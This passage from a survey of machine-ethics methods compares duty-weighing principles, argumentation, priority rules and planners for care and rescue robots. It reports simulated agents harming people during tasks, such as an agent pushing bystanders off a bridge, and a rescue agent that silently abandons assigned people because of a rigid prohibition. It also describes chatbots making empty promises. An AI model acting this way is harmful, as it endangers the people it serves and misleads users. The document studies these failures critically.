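A is strictly preferable to B because it is two degrees better on immobility, which satisfies clause 1. B is strictly preferable to C because it is one degree better on harm and only one degree worse on immobility, which satisfies clause 10. C is strictly preferable to A for the same reason. These preferences form a cycle, so whichever action the robot takes, another is preferable under its principle. A nurse would probably choose B, which prevents the most harm and respects the patient's wishes, although it leaves him in his chair a little longer.

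### Conflicts that the clauses leave undecided

If two actions each satisfy a clause when compared with the other, Liao and colleagues conclude that there is no ethical justification for choosing one over the other. Anderson and Anderson let the robot pick any action that ties for first. This is reasonable if the actions are equally good, but a tie can also mean that two clauses contradict each other.

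One such tie occurs in Liao and colleagues' example of a refusal with a low battery. Charging scores 2 for readiness, while seeking a task scores −1. Charging is three degrees better on readiness and two degrees worse on doing good, which exactly meets the bounds of clause 9. Seeking a task is two degrees better on doing good and three degrees worse on readiness, which satisfies clause 4, so neither action is preferable. Liao and colleagues miss this when they write that the low battery leaves the rules for comparing actions unchanged. The tie is harmless in their example because warning and notifying both rank higher. It would matter if the two actions kept these degrees at a quiet time, when the robot only had to choose between charging and seeking a task.

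A tie between immobility and harm is more worrying. Suppose one action is one degree better at preventing immobility, another is one degree better at minimising harm, and they are otherwise the same. The first satisfies clause 2 and the second satisfies clause 10, so they tie. They still tie if the second action is four degrees better on harm, the largest difference the scale allows, because clause 2 doesn't limit how much worse the first action can be on harm.

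If the first action is two degrees better on immobility, clause 1 is enough to make it the preferred action, however much harm it does. Taken literally, the clause means that the robot should get a patient moving even if this seriously injures him. As with the car that stays in its lane and hits someone, this is probably because no training case set a large harm against immobility.

Whether the robot would ever face such a choice depends on the degrees its decision tree produces. Finding out would require comparing all 15 pairs of actions in each of the 1,024 situations, or 15,360 comparisons, and checking the 20 possible groups of three actions in each for circular preferences. A computer could do this in moments, and an ethicist could then judge the undecided pairs.

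### From a ranking to arguments

A ranked list shows which action the robot chose but doesn't explain why. Liao and colleagues therefore use assumption-based argumentation to translate the ranking into arguments for and against each action.

*A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation* introduces the method with a person on a walk whose friend offers the group some lasagne. She argues that she should take it because good food makes her happy. She then argues against this, because she probably has no fork and her hands are dirty. The method represents such reasoning with three ingredients:

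- **Rules** lead from premises to a conclusion, such as "if I have no fork and my hands are dirty, I should not eat".
- **Assumptions** are premises that the reasoner adopts without proof and may have to give up, such as "I will eat" and "I have no fork".
- **Contraries** are the statements that count against assumptions. The contrary of "I have no fork" is "I have a fork".

An argument uses rules to reach a conclusion from assumptions. It attacks another argument if its conclusion is the contrary of one of the other's assumptions. Suppose a person has an argument for eating. The argument that she should not eat because her hands are dirty attacks it. If she adds that she may have a fork, this new argument attacks the one about dirty hands and so defends the argument for eating. A set of arguments is defensible if its members do not attack each other and the set attacks every argument that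 attacks one of them.

In the tutorial, the extra argument justifies taking the lasagne "dialectically (although possibly not ethically)". The robot's arguments have the same limitation, because the method tests a conclusion only against objections that the system can produce, and the robot can produce objections only from its degrees and its ten clauses.

For the robot, Liao and colleagues make one assumption about each action, which is that its duty profile is acceptable. The contrary is that the profile is not acceptable. They use two kinds of rule:

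1. If an action's profile is acceptable, the robot should take that action.
2. If an action's profile is acceptable and it passes a clause against another action, the other action's profile is not acceptable.

The first rule applies only to actions that satisfy at least one duty. After a refusal, reminding and engaging satisfy no duty, so the remaining candidates are warning, notifying, seeking a task and charging.

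The argument for warning has one step, from the assumption that the profile of warning is acceptable to the conclusion that the robot should warn the patient. No action satisfies a clause when compared with warning, so nothing attacks the argument.

The argument for charging similarly assumes that the profile of charging is acceptable. But subtracting the profile of charging from that of warning gives (0, −1, 2, 0, 0, −1, 0), which passes clause 7. So if the profile of warning is acceptable, the profile of charging is not. This second argument attacks the argument for charging, and nothing attacks it, because it depends only on the profile of warning.

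Liao and colleagues list six such objections between the four actions:

| Objection | Clause | Does it stand? |
|---|---|---|
| Warn against charge | 7 | Yes |
| Notify against charge | 7 | No, because warn defeats notify |
| Seek task against charge | 4 | No, because warn defeats seek task |
| Warn against notify | 5 | Yes |
| Warn against seek task | 7 | Yes |
| Notify against seek task | 7 | No, because warn defeats notify |

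The argument for warning the patient survives, along with its three objections to the alternatives. Seeking a task also ranks above charging, but the objection to charging on that basis fails because it relies on a profile that the robot has already rejected. The robot should therefore give the need to warn the patient, rather than the option of seeking a task, as its reason for not charging.

### The link between chosen and justified actions

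Liao and colleagues prove that an action can come first in a ranking exactly when the argument for it belongs to at least one defensible set. If only one action can come first, its argument belongs to every set that includes all the arguments that set defends. Without this correspondence between rankings and arguments, an explanation built from the arguments could justify an action that the robot had not chosen.

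When two actions tie for first place, each attacks the other, and there are two defensible sets. Liao and colleagues illustrate this with a standard example from logic. Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. One can consistently defend either conclusion about Nixon, but not both. A robot facing a tie can likewise justify either action equally well.

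The proof assumes that the first action in the ranking is at least as good as every other action. Comparing neighbours would guarantee this if the relation were transitive, but clause 5 makes it non-transitive. In the example with three levels of readiness, the sorting routine can therefore put the worst action first. The argument for that action belongs to no defensible set, because the argument for the best action attacks it and no argument successfully counters that attack. The theorem holds if "ranking" means a list in which every action is at least as good as all those after it, but a sorting routine may not return such a list.

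Ignoring actions that satisfy no duty causes a second problem. Liao and colleagues reason that such actions are less preferable from the start, but the clauses sometimes rank them above actions that do satisfy a duty. Suppose one action scores 0 for every duty, and another scores 1 for readiness, −2 for autonomy and 0 for the rest. The first passes clauses 3 and 5 against the second, and the second passes none against the first, so the first is strictly preferable. But because the first satisfies no duty, the method constructs no argument for it and justifies the second, which violates the patient's autonomy for a small gain in readiness.

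Both problems have simple solutions. The designers could construct arguments for all six actions. They could also have the robot check its first choice against the other five before acting, and reject it if another action is strictly preferable. This check would catch the error in the readiness example, but it would also reject every action in a circle like A, B and C, whose arguments belong to no defensible set.

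One way to resolve a circle of attacks between arguments is to weight the attacks, as Baldi and colleagues do. They give each attack a strength and let the system ignore attacks whose total strength is within a set budget. In one of their examples, a attacks b with strength 2, b attacks c with strength 1, and c attacks a with strength 4. With no budget, no defensible set contains any of the three arguments. With a budget of 1, the system can ignore the attack on c. Then c defeats a, the only attacker of b, so b and c are both justified. Baldi and colleagues intend the system to present such solutions with the strength of the attacks each one ignores, so that a person can decide how serious a violation to accept. The eldercare robot would need these strengths as new inputs, because its clauses record only whether one action beats another.

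### What the robot could tell the patient

Liao and colleagues explain the rejection of charging by referring to degrees. Minimising harm with degree 1 is preferable to maintaining readiness with degree 1, even though warning violates autonomy with degree −1. Both actions are equally bad for doing good, so they leave that duty out of the explanation. An engineer could use this, but a patient needs ordinary words. From the same comparisons, the robot could say:

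> "I am warning you that I will tell the nurse if you don't take your medicine, because going without it could harm you. I could have told her straight away, but that would have gone further against your wishes. I could have left you alone and looked for someone else to help, but that would have done nothing about the harm. If missing this dose carried no risk, I would have left you alone."

Each sentence matches something in the calculation. The second gives the one-degree difference in autonomy between warning and notifying. The third gives the two degrees of harm that separate warning from seeking a task, and "someone else to help" refers to the greater good that seeking a task would do. The last sentence is true because seeking a task would come first if every action scored 0 for harm and the other degrees stayed the same.

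The patient would have most reason to question the first sentence. The robot has a degree for harm, but none of its ten perceptions records which medicine he refused, so in Liao and colleagues' model it would give the same explanation for a vitamin tablet as for a heart drug. If the patient asked how the medicine would help him, the robot would have to refer him to the nurse.

A shorter explanation may also be better. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied programs that choose actions based on beliefs, desires and intentions. People who ask why an agent did something often want to know why it did that *instead of* something else. In one of Winikoff's examples, an agent fetches its own staff card so that it can get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague who had better coffee in her office was not there. If the question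 is why the agent fetched its own card instead of borrowing a colleague's, two parts are enough: it had a card, and it preferred to use its own.

Winikoff tested such explanations on people and found some evidence that they preferred contrastive ones, and that these led to more trust and a greater sense of understanding. But explaining had no clear benefit overall, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none.

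These results suit the value-driven agent, because its clauses already compare two actions at a time. It is harder to work out which alternative the patient has in mind. When a question does not name one, Winikoff's method covers every possible alternative and includes each factor relevant to any of them. The robot would then have to explain why it rejected each of the five other actions. A patient who has just refused his medicine most likely wants to know why the robot won't leave him alone, so the first and third sentences of the explanation above might be enough.

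### Is a clause a reason?

If the patient asks why preventing harm should count for more than his wishes, the robot can name clause 7. Researchers call this kind of report on a step in the program a trace. It does not give the patient a reason, meaning a consideration that counts in favour of the action. Liao and colleagues cite research on expert systems, programs that give specialist advice, which found that justifying the advice changed users' attitudes to the system more than a trace did. That is a good argument for offering justifications, but it does not show that they are sound, since people can find a bad argument persuasive.

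Some clauses explain a choice better than others. Clause 7 requires an action to be better on harm, so any action that passes it has at least one advantage, whereas clause 5 requires none. Liao and colleagues cite clause 5 to explain why warning beats notifying, but that clause would hold even if the two actions had identical profiles. Clause 3 also holds, and it requires an advantage of at least one degree on autonomy, which is the reason a patient would recognise. Only clause 5 supports charging over engaging, so the reason has to come from the duty differentials, where charging is two degrees better on readiness. The robot should therefore build its explanations from the duty differentials and use the clauses to check that the chosen action's disadvantages are small enough.

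*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) argues that a machine can be an agent even if its algorithm fully explains and predicts its behaviour, as long as the behaviour can also be explained by reasons that the machine gives. On this view, the robot's reasons can be genuine even though it follows clauses. The robot also passes a modest test of whether those reasons matter to its choice, because it no longer gives the warning when the difference in harm is removed. It fails the test in a tie, where it can give reasons for either action but none for choosing between them.

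The patient can still ask why anyone should accept clause 7. Anderson and Anderson propose tracing a clause back to the cases that produced it, so that the robot can support its choice by analogy with cases ethicists have judged. GenEth already displays these links to the ethicist. Liao and colleagues leave the links out of their formal model and name them as future work, so the explanations in their paper don't go beyond the clause. With the links, the robot could tell the patient that ethicists agreed about a case like his, and he could argue that his case is different.

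*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) sets a higher standard for agents that share people's homes. It uses formal argumentation to apply the moral theory of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which an action is permissible if it follows from principles that nobody affected could reasonably reject. Agreement among ethicists would not meet this standard, because the patient's objections also count. Clause 7 is open to such an objection because it allows one degree of harm to outweigh any violation of autonomy. A patient whose religion forbids the medicine, and who understands the danger, could reasonably reject a principle that gives his decision so little weight. MedEthEx's clauses would support his decision, while the eldercare robot would warn him.

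## Ordering duties by priority rules

A designer can build an agent from rules and an order of priority among them, without scoring any actions. Facts about the situation give rise to obligations, and when two obligations conflict, the one from the higher-ranked rule prevails. A patient would find it easier to argue about a rule such as "if a patient refuses his medicine, leave him alone", or about which of two rules should come first, than about the lower bounds on duty differentials in clause 7.

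### Horty's default rules

The philosopher John Horty developed a logic for this kind of reasoning. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, uses it to build a learning agent. In Horty's account, a reason is a fact that supports a conclusion through a default rule, written X → Y. If X holds, Y is obligatory unless a higher-priority rule defeats the default.

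Suppose that a care robot has two rules:

- The refusal rule: if the patient has refused the medicine, do not notify the nurse.
- The harm rule: if missing the dose will harm the patient, notify the nurse.

Both facts hold for a patient who has refused a medicine he needs. To work out what it ought to do, the robot looks for a set of rules that it can accept together. A rule belongs in the set exactly when it passes three tests:

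1. The fact in the rule holds.
2. The rule's conclusion does not contradict the conclusions of the rules in the set.
3. No higher-ranked rule whose fact also holds supports a contrary conclusion.

If neither rule ranks above the other, there are two such sets, one containing only the refusal rule and the other only the harm rule. If the harm rule ranks higher, it defeats the refusal rule, and the robot notifies the nurse. The refusal rule takes effect again as soon as missing the dose would do no harm. In this respect the rule resembles one of Ross's prima facie duties, although Ross did not believe duties had a fixed ranking.

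Horty describes two views of the unranked case. On the conflict account, an obligation holds if at least one acceptable set supports it, so the robot ought to notify the nurse and also ought not to. On the disjunctive account, an obligation holds only if every acceptable set supports it, so the robot ought to do one or the other. Dargasz's thesis swaps these two definitions, but her agent follows the disjunctive account as defined here, picking one acceptable set at random and acting on it.

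Notifying and not notifying contradict each other in any situation. Other obligations conflict only in some situations, so Dargasz defines conflict by what the agent can do. For each obligation φ, the agent works out T(φ, s), the set of actions available in situation s that would be a step towards fulfilling φ. Two obligations φ and ψ conflict in s if T(φ, s) ∩ T(ψ, s) is empty, so that no available action is a step towards fulfilling both. The definition compares obligations only in pairs, so it can miss a conflict among three. If a robot has three possible actions and each of three prohibitions rules out a different one, any two prohibitions leave one action open, but all three leave none.

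### The bridge world

Dargasz tests her agent in a simulated seven-by-seven grid, where a bridge over a river joins two shores. The agent has to carry a parcel from the northern shore to a spot on the southern one while people walk around the same area. People may fall into the water if the agent collides with them on the bridge, or at a dangerous spot along the southern shore. Anyone who falls in drowns after a while unless the agent helps them out.

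The agent has two rules, each tied to a morally relevant fact. If a person is on the bridge, the agent must not push them off. If a person is in the water, it must rescue them. The rules conflict when someone on the bridge is blocking the way to someone who is drowning.

At each step, a reasoning unit collects the facts that hold, works out which obligations conflict, and applies Horty's tests. If these tests yield only the prohibition on pushing, a shield uses a neural network to score each action's risk of pushing someone and blocks any action that scores above 0.8. The agent then takes whichever remaining action is best for its delivery. If they yield the duty to rescue, the agent puts its delivery aside and follows a rescue policy, meaning a learned way of choosing an action in each situation. Dargasz trained this policy by reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns how to rescue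 someone by trial and error from numerical rewards.

The agent starts with no moral rules. A moral judge watches what it does and, when it breaks an obligation, tells it which one and why. For example, if the agent carries on with its delivery while someone is in the water, the judge tells it that it should have attempted a rescue because a person was in the water. The agent adds this as a rule and ranks it above the rules it was acting on. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) had already proposed this combination of Horty's rules and a judge. In Dargasz's experiments, the judge is a small program that ranks rescuing above not pushing. She intends people, perhaps including ethicists, to take over the role.

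The algorithm in the thesis cannot resolve disagreement between those people, because it only adds priorities and never removes them. If one judge ranks rescuing first and another later ranks not pushing first, each rule is ranked above the other. Each then defeats the other under Horty's tests, so the agent recognises neither duty and continues its delivery. The Andersons' GenEth handles this better, since it treats contradictory verdicts as a sign that a feature is missing or a scale is too coarse.

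### What the agent did

Dargasz compared her agent with one trained using a method developed by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. The second agent receives a reward for delivering the parcel, plus a weighted moral reward, which is positive for a rescue and negative for a push. The method calculates the smallest weight at which the behaviour with the highest total reward is also the morally best. The weight was 0.53 when the agent always began at its normal starting point, but about 3.5 when it could begin anywhere, because an agent one step away from its delivery needs a large reward to turn back for a rescue.

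Each row of the table covers 1,000 test episodes. In the last three rows, every episode began with one person blocking the bridge and another in the water, and a collision had a 50 per cent chance of pushing someone in.

| World | Agent | Episodes with someone in the water | Rescues | Pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chance events | Rules | 631 | 631 | 44 |
| No chance events | Combined rewards | 874 | 874 | 0 |
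| 10% risk of drowning per step | Rules | 1,000 | 761 | 456 |
| 11% risk of drowning per step | Rules | 1,000 | 719 | 458 |
| 30% risk of drowning per step | Rules | 1,000 | 413 | 450 |

Both agents delivered every parcel, and in the world without chance events both rescued everyone who fell in. The agent with combined rewards made more rescues only because it had learned where the walker would fall in and waited there. The agent with rules often finished its delivery before anyone fell in.

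The 44 pushes are a more important difference. They match the 44 conflicts the agent detected, and each time it put the rescue first, as the judge had taught it. The other agent waited one step for the person on the bridge to move on and still reached the drowning person in time, so waiting served both duties. For Dargasz's agent, waiting counted as a breach of the duty to rescue, because only the next step of its rescue policy fulfills that duty and the policy aims for the fastest rescue. The agent would have waited if T had included every action that left a successful rescue likely, but then it would have needed to estimate the chance of success.

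Dargasz replies that the other agent exploited a detail of the simulation, the fixed time before a person drowns, which a real rescuer would not know. This is a fair criticism of that agent, but it doesn't justify the pushes by the agent with rules. When the risk of drowning was 10 per cent per step, waiting one step would have added that risk for the person in the water but avoided a 50 per cent risk of pushing someone else in. The agent with rules never compared these risks. When the risk of drowning was 30 per cent per step, it failed in more than half of its rescues and still pushed people in at the same rate, because the two facts that trigger its rules had not changed.

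Dargasz acknowledges that her agent's reasoning ignores consequences and their probabilities. She relates this to the charge of fanaticism made against moral theories that forbid breaking a rule even to prevent a catastrophe. She also sees an advantage in it, because an agent that maximises its expected reward might suddenly change its behaviour when the risk of drowning rises from 10 to 11 per cent, although nobody chose that threshold or thinks it matters morally. But a sensible rescuer would also change course at some level of risk, so having the judge choose a threshold would be better than having none.

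Keeping the rules separate from the learned skills makes the agent easier to repair. When Dargasz moved the dangerous spot from the shore to the bridge, her agent made only 99 rescues in 396 episodes with someone in the water, and the other agent made 61 in 791. She restored her agent's performance by retraining only the rescue policy, whereas the other agent needed a new weight and complete retraining. On a nine-by-nine grid with three bridges, calculating the weight exceeded the two-hour limit. Her agent still delivered every parcel, with 568 rescues in 577 episodes and 40 pushes in 40 conflicts.

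An agent can still behave wrongly when its rules and their order are right. In a world with two bridges, Dargasz moved a person from the left bridge to the right one. Her agent then pushed the person off in 438 of 1,000 episodes without detecting a conflict, because its risk network had learned only the old position. The agent had also learned only to avoid collisions, whereas the judge's version of the prohibition required it to stay off a bridge while anyone was on it. As with the eldercare robot's decision tree, an auditor who read only the rules would miss these problems.

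### Ranking values instead of rules

Dargasz's agent gets its priorities from a judge's verdicts. Other researchers derive them from the values that actions or rules serve. In value-based argumentation, which Trevor Bench-Capon introduced, an attack on an argument succeeds unless the attacked argument's value ranks higher than the attacker's. The arguments for notifying the nurse and for leaving the patient alone attack each other, so which one prevails depends on whether a person ranks health or autonomy first. Bench-Capon and Sanjay Modgil have used this kind of reasoning to justify both complying with norms and violating them.

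The method also identifies conclusions that do not depend on anyone's ranking. If the doctor has cancelled the prescription, for example, that fact attacks the argument for notifying the nurse. Facts normally outrank values, so everybody should agree to leave the patient alone. In a home where staff and residents rank values differently, a robot could act on such conclusions at once and ask for guidance only on the others.

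Serramia and colleagues (2018) use values at an earlier stage, to choose the norms agents will follow. According to Liao and colleagues, the method links norms to the moral values they express and uses the relative weights of those values to calculate which norms take precedence. A care home that gives privacy more weight than efficiency would have its robot knock and wait before entering a room, even if that put it behind schedule. The robot could then follow the norm without considering the values again.

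Liao and colleagues object that the values in this work are arbitrary, because no ethicists support the choice. They also object that values are unlikely to form the complete ranking the method assumes. They add that the method overlooks actions that serve several values or violate some, and ignores how far an action satisfies or violates a duty. They conclude that such combinations probably need something more complex than a ranking, such as their own learned principle.

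The objection that a ranking would be arbitrary is the weakest, since a care home could take its ranking from ethicists, or from residents and staff. The Andersons' own robot relies on degrees drawn from a single ethicist's examples. Bench-Capon's approach doesn't need one complete ranking for everybody, because each person can supply their own.

The objection about degrees is stronger, and two of MedEthEx's training cases support it. When the religious patient refuses the antibiotic, respect for autonomy is the only duty that favours accepting his decision, and accepting it is right, so autonomy must rank above the other two duties. When the cancer patient refuses chemotherapy, autonomy is again the only duty that favours accepting, but accepting is wrong, so autonomy cannot rank first. No strict ranking of the three duties fits both verdicts. This argument depends only on the signs of the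 duty differentials, so changing the scale would not help, although it did for fixed weights.

But a designer can rank rules instead of duties, and rules can include more facts. Take these three, each of which outranks the one before it:

1. If the patient refuses the treatment, accept the refusal.
2. If the refusal risks any harm or the loss of a large benefit, try again to change the patient's mind.
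3. If the refusal is fully autonomous, accept it.

These rules give the same verdict as MedEthEx in all 18 of its cases. Someone applying them must still judge whether a benefit is large, but doesn't have to subtract one degree from another. The order works because the rule about harm comes between two rules about autonomy, one for any refusal and one for a fully autonomous refusal. Such rules are hard to find unless one already has the 18 verdicts, which the Andersons' program worked out from four of them.

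### Rules with "unless"

The same three rules can be written as one sentence in which "unless" introduces each higher-ranked rule as an exception to the one before it. Engineers use this pattern to write SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules for assistive robots. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) studies an example for a nursing home. If a resident asks the robot to open the curtains, it should open them, unless the resident is undressed, in which case it should refuse and explain why, unless the resident is highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

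They translate the rule into logic so that a program can apply it. Given a request, it has three parts:

- dressed → open the curtains
- not dressed and not highly distressed → keep them closed and explain
- not dressed and highly distressed → open the curtains

The position of each exception therefore determines its priority. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), which is about enforcing such rules while a robot is working, also gives the last "unless" clause priority over the others.

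But "dressed" and "highly distressed" are matters of degree. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) handles them with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. In its example, the resident gives each type of clothing a number, such as 0.4 for a top, 0.5 for trousers or a skirt, and 0.8 for a nightgown, and counts as dressed at a total of 0.8 or more. A top and trousers add up to 0.9, so the robot may open the curtains, but a top alone is not enough. The system estimates distress from blood pressure, temperature and heart rate, taking age into account. These numbers only determine whether a fact holds, and the order of the clauses still determines which duty prevails. The resident can set her own standard of modesty, but heart rate is a poor guide to distress because it also rises when she climbs the stairs.

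Robots need many such rules, and rules that are sensible on their own can clash. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give an example from a home-care robot called ALMI, which has these two rules among others:

- The smoke rule: when the smoke alarm goes off, call emergency support within two minutes.
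- The fall rule: when someone is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless they do not agree to it, in which case do not call for four minutes.

Suppose a woman falls and doesn't agree to a call, and the smoke alarm goes off one minute later. The smoke rule requires the robot to call by the third minute, but the fall rule forbids it to call before the fourth. An automated check finds this conflict by translating the rules into a formal model of events and time and searching for a sequence of events in which the robot cannot obey both. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. The robot then always has time to call after the ban ends, but with this change alone it might have to wait most of a minute during a fire. They also describe a version in which the alarm takes priority, which is better because the robot can call immediately.

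Another check shows that the fall rule is too restrictive. To respect the person's autonomy, it bans the robot from calling for help without her agreement. But an unconscious person cannot make a decision for the robot to respect, so the robot could never call for help on her behalf. The proposed solution is to apply the ban only if the person is responsive, which the robot would test by asking whether she is all right and looking for a reaction.

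*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool that looks for five kinds of fault:

- a rule that leads to a violation whenever it applies;
- a rule that leads to one only in particular situations;
- a redundant rule;
- a set of rules that blocks something desirable;
- a set of rules that allows something undesirable.

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) describes how a program can find conflicts in particular situations. The program looks for a history in which the robot has broken no rule so far, but every possible continuation breaks one. In one example, the robot has 30 minutes left to open the curtains when another rule forbids it to open them for the next 30 minutes. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends first repairing rules that always cause a violation, then those that do so only in some situations,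 and finally redundant rules.

These checks are an advantage over the eldercare robot's principle, which could be used without anyone first looking for its contradictions and circular preferences. But they do not determine which rule should take priority. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a case in which one rule requires the robot to notify a caregiver and another blocks it. Avoiding harm then conflicts with autonomy and privacy, much like in the case of the refused medicine. People have to decide such cases, although *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) offers them help from a language model. The checks also depend on what people specify. A program can tell that the fall rule blocks something desirable only if someone has specified that an unconscious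 person should get help.

### When a fixed order is better than weighing

A fixed order works best when the agent cannot estimate the stakes and one kind of mistake is nearly always worse than the other. ALMI can't easily distinguish a fire from burnt toast, but a needless call does little harm and a missed fire may kill someone, so the smoke rule should come first. A fixed order also prevents many small benefits from adding up to outweigh a grave wrong, which was the problem with Hooker and Kim's 10,000 shareholders. It also helps people predict what the agent will do. A resident can rely on a rule that the robot never calls her family without her permission, but she has no such assurance if it calls whenever it estimates that the benefits are large enough.

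Priority rules work badly when the stakes vary widely but the facts mentioned in the rules stay the same. Suppose a robot ranks keeping its commitments above doing good, and has promised to bring a resident her newspaper at nine. At one minute to nine, another resident needs help to answer a video call from a daughter who has not spoken to him for years. The robot can't do both in time, so it delivers the newspaper and he misses the call. Almost anyone would help him and deliver the newspaper a few minutes late. Weighing the duties would easily give the right answer, because the breach is trivial and the benefit is large.

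Dargasz's agent is just as rigid about its own task. In one of her simulations, someone is stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. A slightly longer route would let the agent deliver its parcel on the way to the rescue, but it takes the shortest route because any moral duty outranks the delivery. The agent with combined rewards also takes the shortest route, because its weight always puts moral rewards first. Weighting rewards therefore doesn't avoid the problem if the designer chooses the weight to imitate a strict order.

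The designer of the newspaper robot could add an exception for urgent requests when a delay would do little harm. Horty's framework also has a version where the order among rules depends on further reasons. In the bridge world, for example, not pushing could outrank rescuing whenever the person in the water is calm and seems able to stay afloat. Dargasz's agent uses only a fixed order, but she suggests that future work could rank reasons by expected outcomes. A few such exceptions fix the worst cases and keep the rules readable. If the designer needs a separate exception for every combination of a small breach and a large benefit, scoring the breach and the benefit would be simpler.

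## Combining prohibitions, outcomes and commitments in a planner

At one minute to nine, the newspaper robot could no longer both keep its promise and help with the video call. It could have delivered the paper ten minutes earlier and then been free to help. The eldercare robot can't think ahead either. It has a duty to honour commitments, but it perceives a reminder only once it is due. If it leaves to help someone on another floor two minutes before then, no duty degree counts against the trip. An agent can avoid breaking an earlier promise by doing a good deed only if it works out what situation its actions will leave it in later.

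*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines a commitment as an action that a debtor owes to a creditor. The action falls due once a condition holds, must happen within a set time, and is no longer owed if something releases the debtor. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan) calls a duty of this kind an achievement obligation, meaning that after a trigger the agent must bring something about before a deadline. An agent can check a prohibition one action at a time, but a series of detours that each look harmless can make it miss the deadline of an achievement obligation.

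A commitment also has to make the agent act. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) uses norms only as "guard rails" on plans the agent has already chosen. If Karli tells their agent that it must share her health conditions with her children, the agent is then permitted to share them but forms no intention to do so. Likewise, a commitment to rescue someone would not make a robot built this way set out.

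### Five agents in a rescue simulation

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) combines a prohibition, a concern for outcomes and a commitment in one planner. A rebel here is an agent that departs from its orders for moral reasons. The agents drive a rescue vehicle across a grid. A user tells the agent to rescue one person, and the agent may come across others on the way. The vehicle has room for two and delivers people to a safe haven in one corner. Anyone not picked up before a deadline dies. The vehicle can cross hazard zones, such as areas of fire or flood, but entering one breaks a norm.

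All five agents start with the same plan, which is to fetch the assigned person and drive to the haven. They differ in when they change it:

- The **amoral** agent never does.
- The **utilitarian** agent looks for people within five cells whenever it is about to move and has room. It adds a pickup if its utility just after the pickup would be higher than it is now.
- The **deontic** agent replaces its next step if another available step would keep it out of a hazard zone. It ignores everyone except the assigned person.
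- The **utilitarian-deontic** agent adds pickups as the utilitarian agent does, but only if they respect the prohibition.
- The **dutiful** agent applies both of those tests and a third, which is whether it could still reach the assigned person in time after the detour. It may add only one extra rescue per mission.

The utility of a state is 100 for each person rescued, plus 50 for each person in the vehicle, minus 100 for each death, minus hazard exposure and time.

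In the study's illustration, the user assigns the agent to pick up John, and the direct route to him runs through hazards. The amoral agent drives straight to him. The utilitarian agent starts along the same route but detours through more hazards to pick up Sheila, and misses the deadline for saving John. The deontic agent reaches John by a safe route. The utilitarian-deontic agent takes a safe route to Sheila and also fails to save John. The dutiful agent determines that John would die if it stopped for Sheila, so it drives to John first and then picks up Max, who is waiting farther on.

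An example with invented distances shows how the utilitarian agent goes wrong. Suppose 10 units of time have passed, the vehicle is empty, and everyone's deadline is at time 45. John is 30 moves ahead of the vehicle and Sheila is 4 moves behind it. No hazards are in the way, and each move takes one unit of time.

- Utility now: −10.
- Utility after picking up Sheila: 50 − 14 = 36.

The agent therefore turns back for Sheila. John is now 34 moves away, so the agent reaches him at 14 + 34 = 48, three units too late. It did not count the 100-point penalty for his death because it scored the state at time 14, when he was still alive. The dutiful agent also calculates a score of 36 for the pickup, but its third test shows that it would then reach John at 48, so it keeps going towards him.

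The utility test hardly restrains any agent. A pickup earns 50 points and each move outside the hazard zones loses one point, so any safe detour to a person within five cells will pass.

### What happened in 1,000 scenarios

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues generated 1,000 random maps of 20 by 20 cells. Each map had five people, all with a deadline of 45, and five hazard zones of 4 by 4 cells. Every agent ran on every map under two conditions. Moving into a hazard cell broke the norm in both, but it took six units of time instead of one in the first condition and no extra time in the second.

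| Agent | Assigned person rescued, hazards slow the vehicle | Assigned person rescued, hazards don't slow it | Enters hazard zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 72.6% | 100% | Yes |
| Utilitarian | Lowest of the five | 63.3% | Yes |
| Deontic | 81.3% | 81.1% | Never |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Relatively few | 50.7% | Never |
| Dutiful | 81.2% | 81.1% | Never |

When hazards slowed the vehicle, the utilitarian agent broke the norm most often and the dutiful agent rescued the most people on average. The deontic agent outperformed the amoral agent at the amoral agent's only task, because driving round a hazard was often quicker than driving through it. The deontic agent lost this advantage in the second condition.

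In the second condition, the dutiful agent still rescued more people per run than the utilitarian-deontic agent, 1.540 against 1.361. Over 1,000 runs, the dutiful agent saved 811 assigned people and 729 others, while the utilitarian-deontic agent saved 507 and 854. Keeping the commitment meant 304 more rescues of assigned people and 125 fewer of others.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that the dutiful agent strikes the best overall balance. But it failed to rescue 19 per cent of the people assigned to it, even when hazards caused no delay. Most of these people were probably inside a hazard zone, since the five zones cover at most 80 of the 400 cells, or 20 per cent of the map. Lack of time can't explain the failures, because the amoral agent reached all of them. The dutiful agent puts the prohibition above the commitment and the commitment above other rescues, and it never weighs one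 against another. It will leave the person it was sent to save in a burning building because entering is forbidden, even when entering would have no other drawback.

An agent with this ranking should at least tell the user about it when it gets the assignment. Tang and colleagues call a promise empty if the agent's tools and set-up give it no way to carry the promise out. For example, a chatbot makes an empty promise if it offers to send a reminder tomorrow but can run only when the user sends a message. They do not count an agent's own prohibitions among the obstacles, but a promise blocked by a prohibition has the same effect on the user. If John is inside a hazard zone and the agent will never enter one, the user needs to know while there is still time to send someone else.

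### Commitment or foresight?

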